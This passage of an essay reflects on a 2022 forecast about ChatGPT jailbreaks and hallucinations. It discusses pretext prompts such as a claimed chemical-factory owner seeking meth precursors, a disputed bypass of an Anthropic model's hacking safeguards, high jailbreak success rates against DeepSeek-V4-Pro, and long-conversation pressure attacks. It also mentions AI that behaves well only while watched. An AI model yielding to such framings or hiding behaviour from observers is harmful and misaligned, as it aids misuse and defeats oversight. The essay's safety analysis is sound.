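Alexander expected OpenAI to solve its publicity problem, partly because users were finding jailbreaks for free. In a few months or years, he thought, ChatGPT might be about as secure as ordinary software, which intelligence agencies and a few obsessives can break while everyone else uses it as intended. But this approach depends on learning from failures, so it would not work for an AI where a single failure was disastrous, or for one clever enough to behave well only while someone was watching. He had asked people at AI companies whether they had a better method for that situation, and they freely admitted they didn't.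 It seemed bad to him that the leading companies could not control their own products, even if nobody cared much about racist jokes or car theft.

Some sceptics later objected that a jailbreak is a way to control an AI, so it can't show that AI is hard to control. They have a point, since the model was doing what a person told it to do and had no plan of its own. But that person was the user, and OpenAI had tried and failed to make the model refuse. Jailbreaks are decent evidence that developers couldn't reliably instil the behaviour they wanted, but much weaker evidence that an AI would act against everyone's wishes, the situation that worried Alexander most.

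Another reader was slightly reassured by the launch because the worst harm so far was small. This reader thought that if models improved in small steps, the first serious accident would probably be bad enough to get attention and funding without being ruinous. OpenAI's defender was less confident, because some safety methods might fail only once an AI was powerful enough to make the failure irreversible.

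It can also be unclear whether an answer is a failure. One reader mentioned a user who claimed to own a chemical factory and asked which substances to protect from thieves who make methamphetamine. The question was obviously a trick to get a list of ingredients, but a real factory owner might ask it too, and shops brief their cashiers on purchases of such ingredients. A similar dispute broke out in June 2026 over an alleged bypass of an Anthropic model's safeguards against hacking. Willison (2026) quoted a defence of the model, according to which the prompts worked because they were requests to fix bugs and test the fixes. On that account, a model that refused them would be worse at protecting software.

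### A forecast about jailbreaks and made-up facts

One participant in the 2022 thread predicted that jailbreaks would be easier to fix, at least well enough for practical purposes, than ChatGPT's habit of making things up. A model picks up that habit in pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning can reinforce it when the example answers contain facts the model doesn't know. Human raters also reward the false statements they miss. Even a model that judged its own confidence perfectly and answered only when at least 95% sure could be wrong in up to 5% of its answers.

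Refusing, by contrast, seemed simpler to learn from examples. The forecaster thought the main difficulty would be devising strong enough attacks to train against. OpenAI's defender also expected developers to solve the problem eventually, but thought blocking particular subjects was hard to learn and the necessary examples would be expensive.

Four years later, jailbreaks are far from fixed. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that "we can usually jailbreak the model", despite several layers of defence. He says training against attacks has been difficult partly because newer models can process much longer conversations, which gives an attacker room to build up pressure and take the model far from the short exchanges that dominated its training. Covering the possible conversations with examples gets exponentially harder as they get longer.

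The results also depend heavily on the developer. Attackers with little skill got harmful help from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, in 98% to 100% of tests on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. One public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked without changes. The best-protected American services have come closer to "practical purposes" on a few dangerous subjects, but they rely on separate filters as well as a model trained to refuse.

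Jailbreaks are harder to compare with made-up facts, because the rate of false statements measures errors in ordinary use, while the jailbreak rate measures failures when someone is trying to cause them. A model that is wrong on only one question in 1,000 could still fail when an attacker tries 1,000 prompts.

Leike's forecast from March 2023 has proved more accurate. He was very optimistic that training against specific attacks could make much of the jailbreaking a lot harder, but wasn't sure the problem would ever go away entirely.
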